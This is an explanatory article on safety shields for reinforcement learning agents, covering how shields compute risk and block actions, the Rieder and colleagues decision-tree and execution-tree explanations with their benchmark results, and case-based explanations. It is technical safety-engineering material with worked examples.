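# Explaining why a reinforcement learning agent's action was allowed or blocked, and whether the explanations help people

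## What does a safety layer do to a learning agent's actions, and what is there to explain?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. Over many runs it learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. Today the policy is usually a neural network. A good policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. A trace is the sequence of states and actions from a single run, recorded or simulated.

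A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of those actions cause harm. Designers can subtract reward for accidents, but this only discourages unsafe actions, and even a fully trained agent may still choose one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review for the *Communications of the ACM*, sorts the remedies into reshaping the reward, adding a separate score for unsafe behavior that the agent must keep low, and blocking unsafe actions when the agent tries to take them.

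The last remedy requires a safety layer, which is any component between the agent and its environment that allows, replaces or blocks proposed actions. In robotics, the same device is called a safety filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a filter that checks each proposed command against defined constraints and modifies or replaces unsafe ones. A shield is a safety layer that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a set threshold.

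Once a safety layer is in place, the behaviour people see has two sources, the agent's learned policy and the safety layer. If a delivery drone flies the long way round a building, the policy may have learned that the detour earns more reward, or the safety layer may have blocked the shorter route, and the flight path alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Before the choice or after it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on the subject, describes two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the agent's choice gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A shield placed after the choice checks the action the agent has picked and substitutes a safe one if necessary. Later writers call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. Both should interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it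 could endanger safety.

The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly an engineering decision. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm because it overwrites the action. Careless overwriting can slow learning, because the agent may credit a reward to an action it never took. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed.

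The shield's placement also affects what there is to explain. Each time a post-shield intervenes, by blocking or replacing an action, there is a clear event to explain, in which the agent proposed one thing and the shield carried out another. With a pre-shield, there may be no proposal to examine. Finding out whether the agent would have taken a forbidden action requires querying the policy without the shield's restrictions. If the shield was active throughout training, the answer may mean little, because the agent never tried that action in that state.

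When a post-shield replaces an action, the choice of substitute also needs explaining. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) leave this choice to the designer, who might use a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action that the agent values most. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared four fallbacks for a learned robot policy, including holding still and retreating, and found that the fallback affected safety and task success substantially more than the form of the safety test did. Explaining only that the original action was unsafe therefore leaves out a good part of the safety layer's decision.

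### How a shield measures risk

To evaluate an action, a shield needs a description of where the action may lead. This description, called the world model, is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. In the running example of Könighofer and colleagues, a drone moves over a grid of cells while the wind pushes it around. From cell 4A, the action "north" takes it to cell 4B with probability p and into a building at 5B with probability 1 − p. The model can omit anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, which often makes it small enough to analyse. The shield's guarantees hold only relative to this model.

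The shield must also account for more than the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Braking has to start long before the edge, so the shield must keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer stop in time. A block can look pointless to someone watching partly because nothing is wrong yet when the shield intervenes.

Shields of that generation treated the environment as an opponent and blocked any action after which the opponent could force an accident. Where some chance of an accident always remains, no policy may satisfy so strict a rule. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, brought in probabilities instead. In the form that Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, the calculation starts from the risk of a state,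 written risk(s, h). This is the probability of breaking the safety requirement within the next h steps from state s if the agent follows the safest possible policy. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The action itself uses up one step, so h − 1 remain. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most ε, the risk threshold, and otherwise blocks it.

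Rieder and colleagues set ε = 0.075 for Frozen Lake, a test environment in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. Using that value, suppose actions A and B can each lead to the same two states, one with a risk of 0.02 and the other with a risk of 0.7.

- Action A leads to the first state with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.088, and the shield blocks it.
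- Action B leads to the first state with probability 0.98 and to the second with probability 0.02. Its risk is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.0336, and the shield allows it.

Nine times out of ten, A ends in the same low-risk state that B usually reaches. About four fifths of A's risk comes from the unlikely branch. A person who has watched A go well several times will find the block hard to understand, and may be wrong to object to it. The verdict also depends on the threshold ε, which somebody chose. With ε = 0.09, the shield would allow both actions. With ε = 0.03, both would exceed the threshold and, if no other actions were available, the shield of Rieder and colleagues would allow B because it is the less risky of the two.

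The formula assumes that the agent takes the safest available actions after B, but a real agent goes on pursuing reward. The figure of 0.0336 is therefore the lowest risk attainable after B, and the actual risk may be higher. The threshold also doesn't limit the risk of a whole mission. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that chooses, at each of four steps, between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always play safe afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The review acknowledges this drawback but accepts it, because a shield that tracked the risks already taken would be conservative and hard to compute.

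A threshold can also be relative to the other available actions. The shield of Jansen and colleagues blocks an action if δ times its risk exceeds the risk of the safest available action, where δ is a chosen number. In the example above, where B is the safest action, δ = 0.5 blocks A (0.044 is more than 0.0336) and δ = 0.3 allows it (0.0264 is less). An accurate reason for blocking A would then be that it is much riskier than B, whereas under ε the reason is that A is too risky whatever the alternatives are.

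### Why a computed shield is still opaque

All of this is arithmetic on a known model, but the result can be hard to read because it is stored in a large lookup table. The computer works out the risk of every action in every state in advance, and the shield then looks it up. Rieder and colleagues report a table of 358 entries for a simulated two-lane highway on which the car keeps a fixed speed. With three lanes and variable speed, the table grows to 232,216 entries.

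Size is only part of the problem. An engineer can find the row for the present state and read 0.088 next to action A. The figure is correct and confirms that the shield followed its rule, but it does not identify the hazard behind the risk or show whether another metre of distance would have changed the decision. The calculation used that information but output only the total. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* concludes that whether shields can be explained in ways that increase trust is still an open challenge.

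### Three different questions

Let A be "keep speed" and B be "brake". A person might ask why the shield blocked A, why it allowed B, or why the agent's policy ranked A highest. The answers to the first two questions lie in the safety layer's world model, safety requirement and threshold. The answer to the third lies in the policy, and the risk formula can't help explain it because the formula doesn't include reward.

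An experiment from the 2025 review shows the difference. A drone had to deliver a package in gusty wind, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between them, but slightly farther from the walls. With ε at 0, it flew all the way around them. An explanation of that detour has to mention the shield, because the agent's preferences would not account for it. The policy still chooses among the routes that a shield allows, and we cannot tell whether a route was a good one from the fact that the shield allowed it.

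*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that people often prefer explanations that name the goal of a robot's behaviour, but that some behaviours are better explained by their enabling conditions, or guards. A shield is a guard in this sense, with no goal beyond the safety requirement. If someone asked why it blocked an action, the answer "the robot is trying to deliver the parcel" would be true but would not explain the block.

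Most research on explaining such agents concerns the policy. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: 176 explain the policy as a whole, 90 single actions and 13 sequences of actions. It has no category for explaining a separate safety layer. The methods in the survey may well carry over to shields, but testing them on a policy does not show that they do.

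### Four kinds of answer

The first question, why the shield blocked "keep speed", can be answered in four ways. An explanation by rule gives a predicate, meaning a yes-or-no test on the state, that the present state meets. For instance, the obstacle is less than 5 m away, and only braking is allowed below that distance. An explanation by past case gives a stored trace in which the car kept its speed in a similar situation and hit the obstacle. An explanation by predicted consequence describes what would probably follow, here a one-in-ten chance of reaching a state where even the best driving fails with probability 0.7. An explanation by contrast compares the blocked action with another one. Here, keeping speed has a risk of 0.088, which is above the limit of 0.075, while braking has a risk of 0.034.

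These explanations differ in how closely they match the shield's actual reasons. Predicted consequences match most closely, because the shield computed its verdict from such predictions. A rule summarizes the table by showing where the boundary between allowed and blocked actions lies, but not what would happen if a blocked action were taken. A past case only illustrates the verdict, because a shield that works by the formula above doesn't use stored traces. This is somewhat different for safety layers that have no world model and estimate risk from experience, since the stored runs may be the data behind the estimate.

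Contrast is more a way of selecting information than a separate source of it. An explanation can contrast by rule (at 6 m the shield would have allowed the action) or by consequence. Saulières describes both forms for policies. Some methods compare the agent's action with one the user proposes, for example by the probability of reaching a final state. Others construct a slightly altered state in which the agent would have acted differently. To answer "why this and not that?" for a shield, an explanation must compare risks. For a policy, it usually compares expected rewards. An interface that mixes the two will confuse people.

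### Who asks, and what would count as a benefit

Few people have worked with a shielded agent. Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has seen limited use even in reinforcement learning research, because the tools and models require expertise that most practitioners lack. Most of what is known about people's needs comes from neighbouring fields.

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes users as needing explanations to decide whether and how to act on a system's outputs. The operator of a shielded robot has to choose between waiting, clearing the obstacle, taking over and reporting a fault. An explanation would help if it made that choice faster or more often correct, but the operator has little time to read one. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person steers a robot through a headset, and a filter altered the commands in 8.45% of eligible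 control cycles in one set-up and 26.78% in another. These commands come from a human and not from a learning agent, but no one could read a separate reason for each intervention at that rate. The headset view shows whether the filter is paused, passing the command unchanged or altering it, but not why.

*Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports similar findings from interviews in manufacturing plants. Machine operators wanted few explanations, in short text, while process engineers wanted the most detailed and varied ones. The operators' wishes also differed sharply between two plants. In the plant where one person ran several lines, operators would probably ask for explanations only when something went wrong with production.

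A developer has more time and a different purpose, which is to find the mistake: a wrong probability in the world model, a hazard missing from the model, or a threshold so strict that the agent cannot do its job. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) predicts that developers will prefer fine technical detail and that lay users will be content with explanations that require less background knowledge. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) warns that an explanation a developer finds extremely helpful may be useless to a regular user.

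A bystander, such as a pedestrian or a passenger, controls nothing. An explanation could help them predict what the machine will do next or judge correctly whether it is safe to be near. Reassurance alone is a poor measure of benefit, since a reassuring explanation of a bad shield does harm. The user studies in *xSRL* (2024), for example, scored how accurately participants answered questions about agents with and without a safety mechanism. Regulators and auditors want documentation that shows compliance, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality they require may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the IEEE's P7001 transparency standard addresses this by setting separate measurable levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders.

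Researchers often don't say whom their explanations are for. Of the 135 papers on self-driving vehicles that *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) examined, only 67 did. In explainable reinforcement learning, Saulières counts 55 papers out of 238 that tested their method in a user study, so any benefit to people in the other 183 is an assumption.

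## How can rules and predicted consequences explain a blocked action?

Rieder and colleagues turn the numbers in a shield's lookup table into three levels of explanation, the first two based on rules and the third on predicted consequences. Level 1 is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label, and it sorts states by how much the shield has to restrict the agent there. Level 2 is a second decision tree for the branch of the first that contains the agent's current state, and its labels are the actions the shield allows. Level 3 shows the most likely ways a single blocked action could end in an accident.

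All three levels use only the world model, safety requirement and threshold that the shield already needs, so nobody has to retrain the agent or look inside its policy.

### Four categories of state

An action counts as safe in a state if its risk is at most ε, and as unsafe otherwise. Rieder and colleagues define four categories of state on this basis:

- In a **safe** state, every action is safe, and the shield leaves the agent alone.
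- In a **critical** state, at least one action is safe and at least one is unsafe. The shield blocks the unsafe ones.
- In a **dangerous** state, no accident has happened yet, but every action has a risk above ε. Blocking them all would leave the agent with nothing to do, so the shield allows the action with the lowest risk.
- An **unsafe** state already breaks the safety requirement. The car has hit the obstacle, for instance.

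Rieder and colleagues call an action unsafe if the shield would normally block it, and a state unsafe if it is an accident. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a safe state as one that offers at least one safe action, which includes both the states that Rieder and colleagues call safe and those they call critical.

When a shield substitutes an action, including in a dangerous state, an accurate explanation depends on the fallback the designer chose. If the shield picks the least risky action, the explanation can compare the actions' risks. A shield that always brakes does so because the designer chose that rule, and braking may not be the least risky option at that moment.

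Rieder and colleagues illustrate their method with a car at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. Some simple invented numbers make it possible to follow such a case through all three levels. Suppose that "keep speed" moves the car forward two positions and "slow down" moves it one. "Brake" stops the car with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the tyres slip, and the car slides forward two positions and is still moving. Reaching the obstacle is a crash, a car that has stopped is out of danger, and ε is 0.075. The risk then depends only on the distance between the car and the obstacle:

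| Distance | Keep speed | Slow down | Brake | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | safe |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | critical |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | critical |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | dangerous |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | dangerous |
| 0 | – | – | – | unsafe |

The risk at each distance depends on the risks at shorter distances. At distance 2, a slide ends in a crash, so braking there has a risk of 0.1. At distance 4, keeping speed takes the car to distance 2, so its risk is also 0.1. Braking at distance 4 can fail too, but a slide then leaves the car at distance 2 with a second chance to stop, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Beyond distance 5, all the risks are at most 0.01, so those states are also safe.

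The car at position 3 is in a critical state, four positions from the obstacle. The shield blocks "keep speed" and allows the other two actions. If the car brakes and slips, it ends up in a dangerous state even though the shield worked as intended. This can happen whenever the threshold ε is above 0. If ε is 0, an agent that starts in a safe or critical state never enters a dangerous one, provided the world model is correct and the shield's lookahead is unlimited.

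### Level 1: where the shield has to step in

Before the agent starts running, the method builds the Level 1 tree from all the states and their categories. Rieder and colleagues use an existing program for this, described in *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021). If all the states in a group have the same label, the group becomes a leaf. Otherwise the program picks a predicate, splits the group into states that pass the test and states that fail it, and repeats the process on each new group. It picks the predicate that makes the two new groups most uniform. This doesn't guarantee the smallest possible tree, because finding that tree is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently in general.

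Machine learning programs usually stop splitting a decision tree early and accept some mistakes so that the tree generalizes to new data. Here the program keeps splitting until every leaf contains states of only one category, so the tree classifies every state in the model exactly as the risk calculation does.

The car's decision tree has seven nodes, three for tests and four for labels. The tests classify a state by the car's distance to the obstacle. The state is safe if the distance is at least 5, critical if it is at least 3 but below 5, dangerous if it is at least 1 but below 3, and unsafe if it is below 1. For the car at position 3, the Level 1 explanation is that the distance to the obstacle is at least 3 but below 5, and that some actions are too risky at such distances.

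The tree is this small because someone gave the program a predicate that uses distance. The basic predicates of Rieder and colleagues compare one variable with a constant, as in "the car's position is at least 3". If the obstacle can be anywhere on the road, no single test of this kind can express that the car is near it. The program would need separate splits for an obstacle at position 7, at position 8 and so on, and the tree would grow with the length of the road even though the rule stayed the same. Users can therefore add their own predicates, built from any function of the variables. Rieder and colleagues recommend functions that measure how far a state is from an accident, such as the distance between two vehicles or the difference between the current temperature and the point of overheating.

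Well-chosen predicates can make a decision tree much smaller. Ashok and colleagues describe a cruise control that must never crash into the car in front but should stay close behind it. Its controller was originally a table of 300,000 lines. Standard tree learning reduced this to a tree of 987 nodes, which they still considered too large to explain. With predicates that an expert derived from the equations of motion, the tree needed only 11 nodes and kept all of the controller's options. This tree was readable enough for them to discover a bug in the original model.

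### Level 2: which actions remain

Level 2 shows which actions the shield blocks, which Level 1 does not. The method computes Level 2 while the agent is running, and only for critical and dangerous states. It finds the leaf of the Level 1 tree that contains the current state, collects all the states in that leaf, and learns a new tree for them with the same predicates. The new tree's labels are sets of actions.

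For the car, the critical leaf contains the states at distances 3 and 4, and one test separates them. If the distance is at least 4, the car may slow down or brake. Otherwise, it may only brake. If someone asks why the car could not keep its speed, this rule covers the current state and those close to it.

One could skip Level 1 and describe the entire shield with a single tree whose labels are sets of actions. Such trees tend to become large because a shield is permissive, meaning it allows every action that is safe enough instead of choosing one. The highway car in the experiments below has up to five actions, so there can be 31 different sets that allow at least one action, whereas Level 1 needs only four labels. The tree must also separate any two states whose allowed sets differ by even one action.

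An explanation of a shield has to preserve the complete set of allowed actions, or it will describe blocks that never happened. This rules out a well-known way of shrinking such trees, in which a program finds an action that is allowed in every state in a group and labels the group with that action alone. Ashok and colleagues used this method to compress their cruise control to three nodes. The resulting controller only decelerates until it reaches minimum speed. It is safe and easy to understand, but it leaves out other actions that the original controller allowed.

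In a dangerous leaf, the Level 2 tree indicates which action is the least risky. It gives the conditions under which braking comes out as the safest action, but not the risks that decided the comparison. The tree therefore only partly explains why that action is the safest one available, although Rieder and colleagues describe it as explaining this.

### Level 3: what could happen

A person may accept that the rule forbids keeping speed at distance 4 and still wonder what harm it would cause. Level 3 addresses this with an execution tree, which shows possible futures after the blocked action. Building the tree takes four steps.

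1. Fix the agent's behaviour. In the present state it takes the blocked action, and in every other state it takes the safest action available. This removes all choice from the world model, and only chance remains.
2. Find the most probable path from the present state to an accident, then the second most probable, and so on.
3. Add up the probabilities of these paths, and stop when the total passes ε.
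4. Merge paths that begin alike, so that they share a trunk and branch where they diverge.

The tree doesn't predict what the agent would have done. Like the risk formula, it assumes the safest possible behaviour after the blocked action.

For the car at position 3, "keep speed" leads to position 5 with certainty. The safest actions there are "brake" and "slow down", which are equally risky. Suppose the tie goes to braking. With probability 0.1, the car then slides into the obstacle at position 7. This one path's probability exceeds 0.075, so the search stops. In words, the explanation would be that if the car keeps its speed now, it will have to brake at position 5, and one time in ten it will slide into the obstacle.

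Most cases need more than one path, and a world model can contain an enormous number of them. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) describes in full the technique that the search relies on. The paper addresses the more general problem of showing that a system driven by chance violates a requirement such as "the probability of an error is at most 0.5". The evidence has to be a set of runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.

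Their central idea is to turn probabilities into distances. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, whereas the length of a route is the sum of its parts. Logarithms convert one into the other. If each step gets the length

length(s, s′) = −log P(s, s′)

then a likely step is short and an unlikely one is long. With natural logarithms, a step of probability 0.9 has length 0.105 and a step of probability 0.1 has length 2.303. Together they measure 2.408, which is −log(0.09), and 0.09 is the probability of taking both steps. The most probable path to an accident is now the shortest route on a map, and fast algorithms for shortest routes have existed for decades.

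Finding several paths is the k-shortest-paths problem, where k is the number of paths wanted. Many algorithms require k at the start, but here the number of paths needed to pass the threshold is not known in advance. Han and colleagues therefore adapt an algorithm that can stop after any path and resume later. For each state one step before the goal, the algorithm keeps the shortest unused path through that state as a candidate. It takes the shortest candidate, replaces it with the next shortest path through the same state, and repeats. It finds the candidates by applying the same procedure one step earlier. Han and colleagues also limit the number of steps to handle a shield with a finite horizon.

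In one example from Han and colleagues, the limit is 0.5 and the five listed paths to the target have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. The search stops after the first three, which add up to 0.55. No two of the paths add up to more than 0.5. Han and colleagues prove that taking the most probable paths first always gives a set with the fewest possible paths, and that this set has the highest total probability of any set that size.

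Even the smallest sufficient set of paths may still be very large. If no single path to an accident has a probability above 0.001, exceeding a threshold of 0.075 takes at least 76 paths. Han and colleagues found that such sets are typically too large. For a protocol by which computers in a ring elect a leader, the number of paths grew doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters. They proposed compressing the set into a regular expression, a short formula that describes many similar paths at once. Rieder and colleagues only merge common beginnings, which makes the picture tidier but doesn't help much if hundreds of paths to an accident diverge early.

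Another limitation of Level 3 is that the tree shows only a lower bound on the risk, because the search stops as soon as the total probability passes ε. Suppose an agent can choose between two blocked actions, one with a risk of 0.08 and the other with a risk of 0.6. If both can fail in many small ways, their execution trees may both stop at about 0.08 and look equally serious. This hardly matters for explaining why the shield blocked an action, since passing the threshold is the entire reason. It matters much more in a dangerous state, where even the action the shield allows has a risk above ε. An execution tree for that action would look just as bad as the trees for the others. To see why the shield preferred it, a person would need the complete risks from the table.

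An execution tree also cannot show why an action is allowed. A few bad futures can prove that the risk is above the limit, but proving that it is below the limit requires accounting for all the bad futures together. Rieder and colleagues offer Level 3 only for unsafe actions.

Rieder and colleagues' definition has a smaller oddity in the first step. As written, the agent takes the blocked action again if chance brings it back to the present state, whereas the shield's calculation assumes the safest action on every later visit. On a slippery surface, where an agent can slide back to where it started, some paths in the tree could therefore contain the blocked action twice. The probabilities of those paths would not be part of the risk that led to the block.

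### "Case-based" without past cases

Rieder and colleagues call their explanations "case-based" in the sense that the method computes Levels 2 and 3 for the agent's present state and, at Level 3, for one particular blocked action. The method does not use case-based reasoning, which in artificial intelligence usually means solving a new problem by looking up similar problems from the past. The world model generates the traces in an execution tree, and none of them need to have actually happened.

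### Ice, highways and runways

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a laptop in three simulated environments. They measured the shield's size by the number of entries in its table and a tree's size by its number of nodes. They compared these sizes for Levels 1 and 2.

In Frozen Lake, each move on the ice has a 0.05 probability of slipping in another direction, and the shield uses ε = 0.075 with no limit on how far it looks ahead. The predicates include the agent's coordinates and the distance to the nearest hole, both overall and in each of the four compass directions. In Rieder and colleagues' example, the Level 1 tree uses these distances to describe concisely where the shield has to intervene. The rule in the Level 2 tree for dangerous states is to move east if the distance to a hole in that direction permits it, and otherwise to head for the nearest safe state. This rule summarizes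 one particular map, and a different arrangement of holes would give a different rule.

At position (6, 7) on that map, the shield blocks a move north. The traces in the Level 3 tree have a total probability of 0.08 of ending in a hole, which is just over the limit of 0.075 and enough to justify the block. The actual risk may be well above the limit, because the search stopped once the total passed 0.075 and didn't count the remaining ways of falling into a hole.

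To test how the method scales, Rieder and colleagues generated random lakes from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 cells, ten for each size. Computing the shield took between 0.15 and 15.4 seconds on average, and learning a tree took about 2 seconds whatever the lake's size. How much the trees shrank the shield depended on the holes. When about 4% of the cells were holes, all the trees stayed small even on very large lakes, but they grew when 20% were holes. Rieder and colleagues attribute this to holes that lie close together. A cell surrounded by several holes becomes dangerous instead of critical, and a tree needs more tests to tell the two categories apart.

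In the highway experiments, a self-driving car must keep 20 m from other vehicles. The threshold ε is 0, so the shield tolerates no risk. The road has two or three lanes, and the car's speed is either fixed or changeable. In the taxiing experiments, an aircraft must stay close to the centre line of a taxiway with a heading error of no more than 20°, and ε is again 0. This model has a deterministic version and one in which the aircraft turns 5° too far in one out of ten steering actions. The last column of the table is the sum of the two before it, which is roughly how much a person would see in a given situation.

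| Environment | Shield table (entries) | Single tree (nodes) | Level 1 | Level 2 (average) | Levels 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed (HW2-f) | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, changeable speed (HW2-c) | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed (HW3-f) | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, changeable speed (HW3-c) | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 | 102.1 |
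| Taxiing, first instance | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Taxiing, second instance | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 | 38 |

The largest case, HW3-c, is also the most favourable. (The paper's appendix gives somewhat different sizes for it, slightly below 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2.) Using a tree makes the description about 420 times smaller, and splitting the tree into levels makes it about five times smaller again.

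When the car's speed is fixed, splitting the tree into two levels does not reduce how much a person has to read. For HW2-f, the single tree and the Level 1 tree each have seven nodes, so anyone who also needs Level 2 has more to read. HW3-f is similar, with 18 nodes against 19.5. In the second taxiing instance, the hierarchy is also one node larger than the single tree. When a shield follows a simple rule, one tree can give the whole rule, and separating the state's risk from the allowed actions only adds a step. The hierarchy helps when the set of allowed actions varies in complicated ways, as it does when the car can change its speed.

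Some of the tree's rules are easy to put into words. In HW2-c, the car may not switch lanes when it is next to another car, and it may accelerate or brake only within its speed range of 20 to 29 m/s. The speed rule seems to reflect a limit of the simulated car more than a hazard on the road. A person who learns only that "accelerate" is unavailable at 29 m/s might mistakenly look for a hazard.

The two taxiing trees show that an explanation can reveal how the shield responds to a change in the world model. On firm ground, the Level 1 tree has a threshold at a heading error of 12°. Above it the shield always intervenes, and below it all states are safe as long as the aircraft has enough room to the side. On slippery ground the threshold drops to 7°. Since the heading changes in steps of 5°, an aircraft that is 10° off course can still be in a safe state on firm ground but not on slippery ground.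 Someone who compared the two trees would quickly see how much a slippery taxiway reduces the safe heading error, which is hardly possible with two tables of 1,100 entries.

Computing the highway shields took between 0.1 and 50 seconds. The Level 1 tree for the largest case took 17.4 seconds, which is acceptable because it is built before the agent starts. Level 2 trees are more of a problem because the method builds them while the agent is running, and the average times range from about 1.3 to 3.6 seconds per tree. A car at 25 m/s covers more than 30 m in 1.3 seconds, so the explanation would arrive after the situation had passed. A designer could avoid this delay by computing all the Level 2 trees in advance, since each belongs to a leaf of the Level 1 tree rather than to a single state, and the number of leaves is limited. This is harder for execution trees, because each belongs to one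 state and one action.

### Is a smaller tree easier to understand?

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size, assuming that smaller trees are easier to understand. This is plausible at the extremes, since nobody can take in the largest of these tables and almost anybody can follow three tests. Between those extremes, size is at best a rough guide to how well people will understand a tree.

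People rarely read a whole tree. To explain one decision, they follow a single path from the top to a label, so their effort depends on the number of tests along it. If every test has two outcomes, a tree of 555 nodes has 278 labels, and its longest path has nine tests when the tree is perfectly balanced. Balanced trees of 57 and 45 nodes have longest paths of five tests each, or ten for both levels together. Real trees are seldom balanced, so either design could have the shorter paths, but having five times fewer nodes does not reduce the effort of understanding one blocked action fivefold.

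A developer or auditor who wants to inspect the complete shield needs the Level 1 tree and all the Level 2 trees. In HW3-c, the Level 1 tree and twelve Level 2 trees of average size would have more nodes in total than the single tree. The hierarchy works well for showing the part of the shield that matters now, but it may make the whole shield longer to present.

Average tree sizes also don't show how large the largest trees are. In HW2-c, the Level 2 trees average 33 nodes because one has 81 and the others are small. How often people would see the large tree depends on how the trained agent drives. Rieder and colleagues plan to focus future explanations on the states that the agent visits frequently, which would show more realistically what people will have to read.

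A user-defined predicate counts as one node however complicated it is. One of the highway predicates is the distance that would remain before the car breaks the 20 m rule if it accelerated now. It is calculated from the gap and the speeds of both cars, and set to 100 when the other car is in a different lane. Testing this quantity makes the tree smaller, but the reader has to know the definition to understand the test. Ashok and colleagues say that in their own tool, predicates that add up several variables with suitable weights can save many splits, but they warn that weights and combinations found by a search procedure can make a tree harder to explain. They also mention that if colours are naively numbered, with red as 0, blue as 1 and green as 2, a tree might contain the test "colour ≤ 2", which would also count as one node.

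The method's most practical weakness is that the best predicates come from people who know the domain. According to Rieder and colleagues, the Level 1 tree for HW3-c is large because of special cases, such as a car that can escape into the right-hand lane and still brake in time behind the vehicle there. A predicate for these cases would shrink the tree drastically, but someone would have to think of it. Ashok and colleagues only partly automate this step. Their program suggests predicates, and an expert accepts, changes or adds to them. An engineer who understands the shield well enough to supply the right predicates may need the explanation least, although the cruise-control bug shows that experts can learn from it too.

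Like the shield, the explanations depend on the world model. In HW3-c, the model was not entirely accurate, and the car crashed a small number of times during training despite the shield. For such a crash, the trees would accurately reflect the shield's mistaken decision to allow the action, but the hazard would be missing from them because it was missing from the model. A developer who knew about the crash could still use the trees to look for the faulty assumption, but an operator would have no warning.

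The experiments involved no human participants. Rieder and colleagues leave a study of how well people understand the explanations to future work, along with generating predicates automatically and using generative AI to put the explanations into language for non-specialists. The results so far support the claim that the trees are much smaller than the tables they replace, but node counts don't measure whether seeing "distance below 5" or a branching picture of possible crashes helps an operator make better decisions.

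## How can past runs explain a new decision?

A past case shows a run that took place, on a road or in a simulator, whereas the execution trees of Rieder and colleagues show possible futures. *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments* (Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok, 2021) uses a speeding penalty to contrast cases with rules. The driver could be given the rule, that a speed of 75 is above the limit of 50, or a case, that another vehicle in a similar situation reached 74 and got a penalty. The case is concrete, but it leaves out the limit, so the driver doesn't learn whether 60 would have been acceptable. The paper's own method uses such cases to train agents, not to inform people.

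### Retrieving the nearest case

*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) describes case-based reasoning as typically having four steps: retrieve similar cases, reuse their solutions, revise those solutions to fit the new problem, and retain the new experience. Explaining a safety layer's decision mainly requires the retrieval step and a well-kept store of cases, because the layer has already made the decision by the time anyone asks about it.

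A stored case needs at least a state, the action taken there and the outcome within a set time limit. The limit matters because a run can go well for ten steps and crash at the eleventh. The store may also record whether the shield allowed or blocked the action, but that supports a weaker explanation. "The shield also blocked this at 5 m" shows that the shield is consistent, but it isn't evidence of danger in the way that "a car that did this at 5 m hit the obstacle" is.

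When the shield blocks an action, a program can look through the stored cases with the same action and show the one whose state is nearest to the present state. A simple measure of distance adds up the differences in each variable, multiplied by weights:

distance = w₁ · |difference in metres| + w₂ · |difference in speed|

Suppose the agent is 4 m from an obstacle at speed 3, and the shield blocks "keep speed". The store contains two cases of an agent that kept its speed:

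| Case | Metres to obstacle | Speed | Outcome | Distance with equal weights | Distance with speed weighted 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | collision | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | no collision | 2 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, A is nearer and supports the block. With speed weighted 0.4, B is nearer, and the explanation from the same store now suggests that the shield should have allowed the action. The switch happens at a speed weight of 0.5. Changing the units can also reverse the explanation. Converting the speeds from metres per second to kilometres per hour increases the speed difference between B and the present from 2 to 7.2, which makes A nearer again even with speed weighted 0.4.

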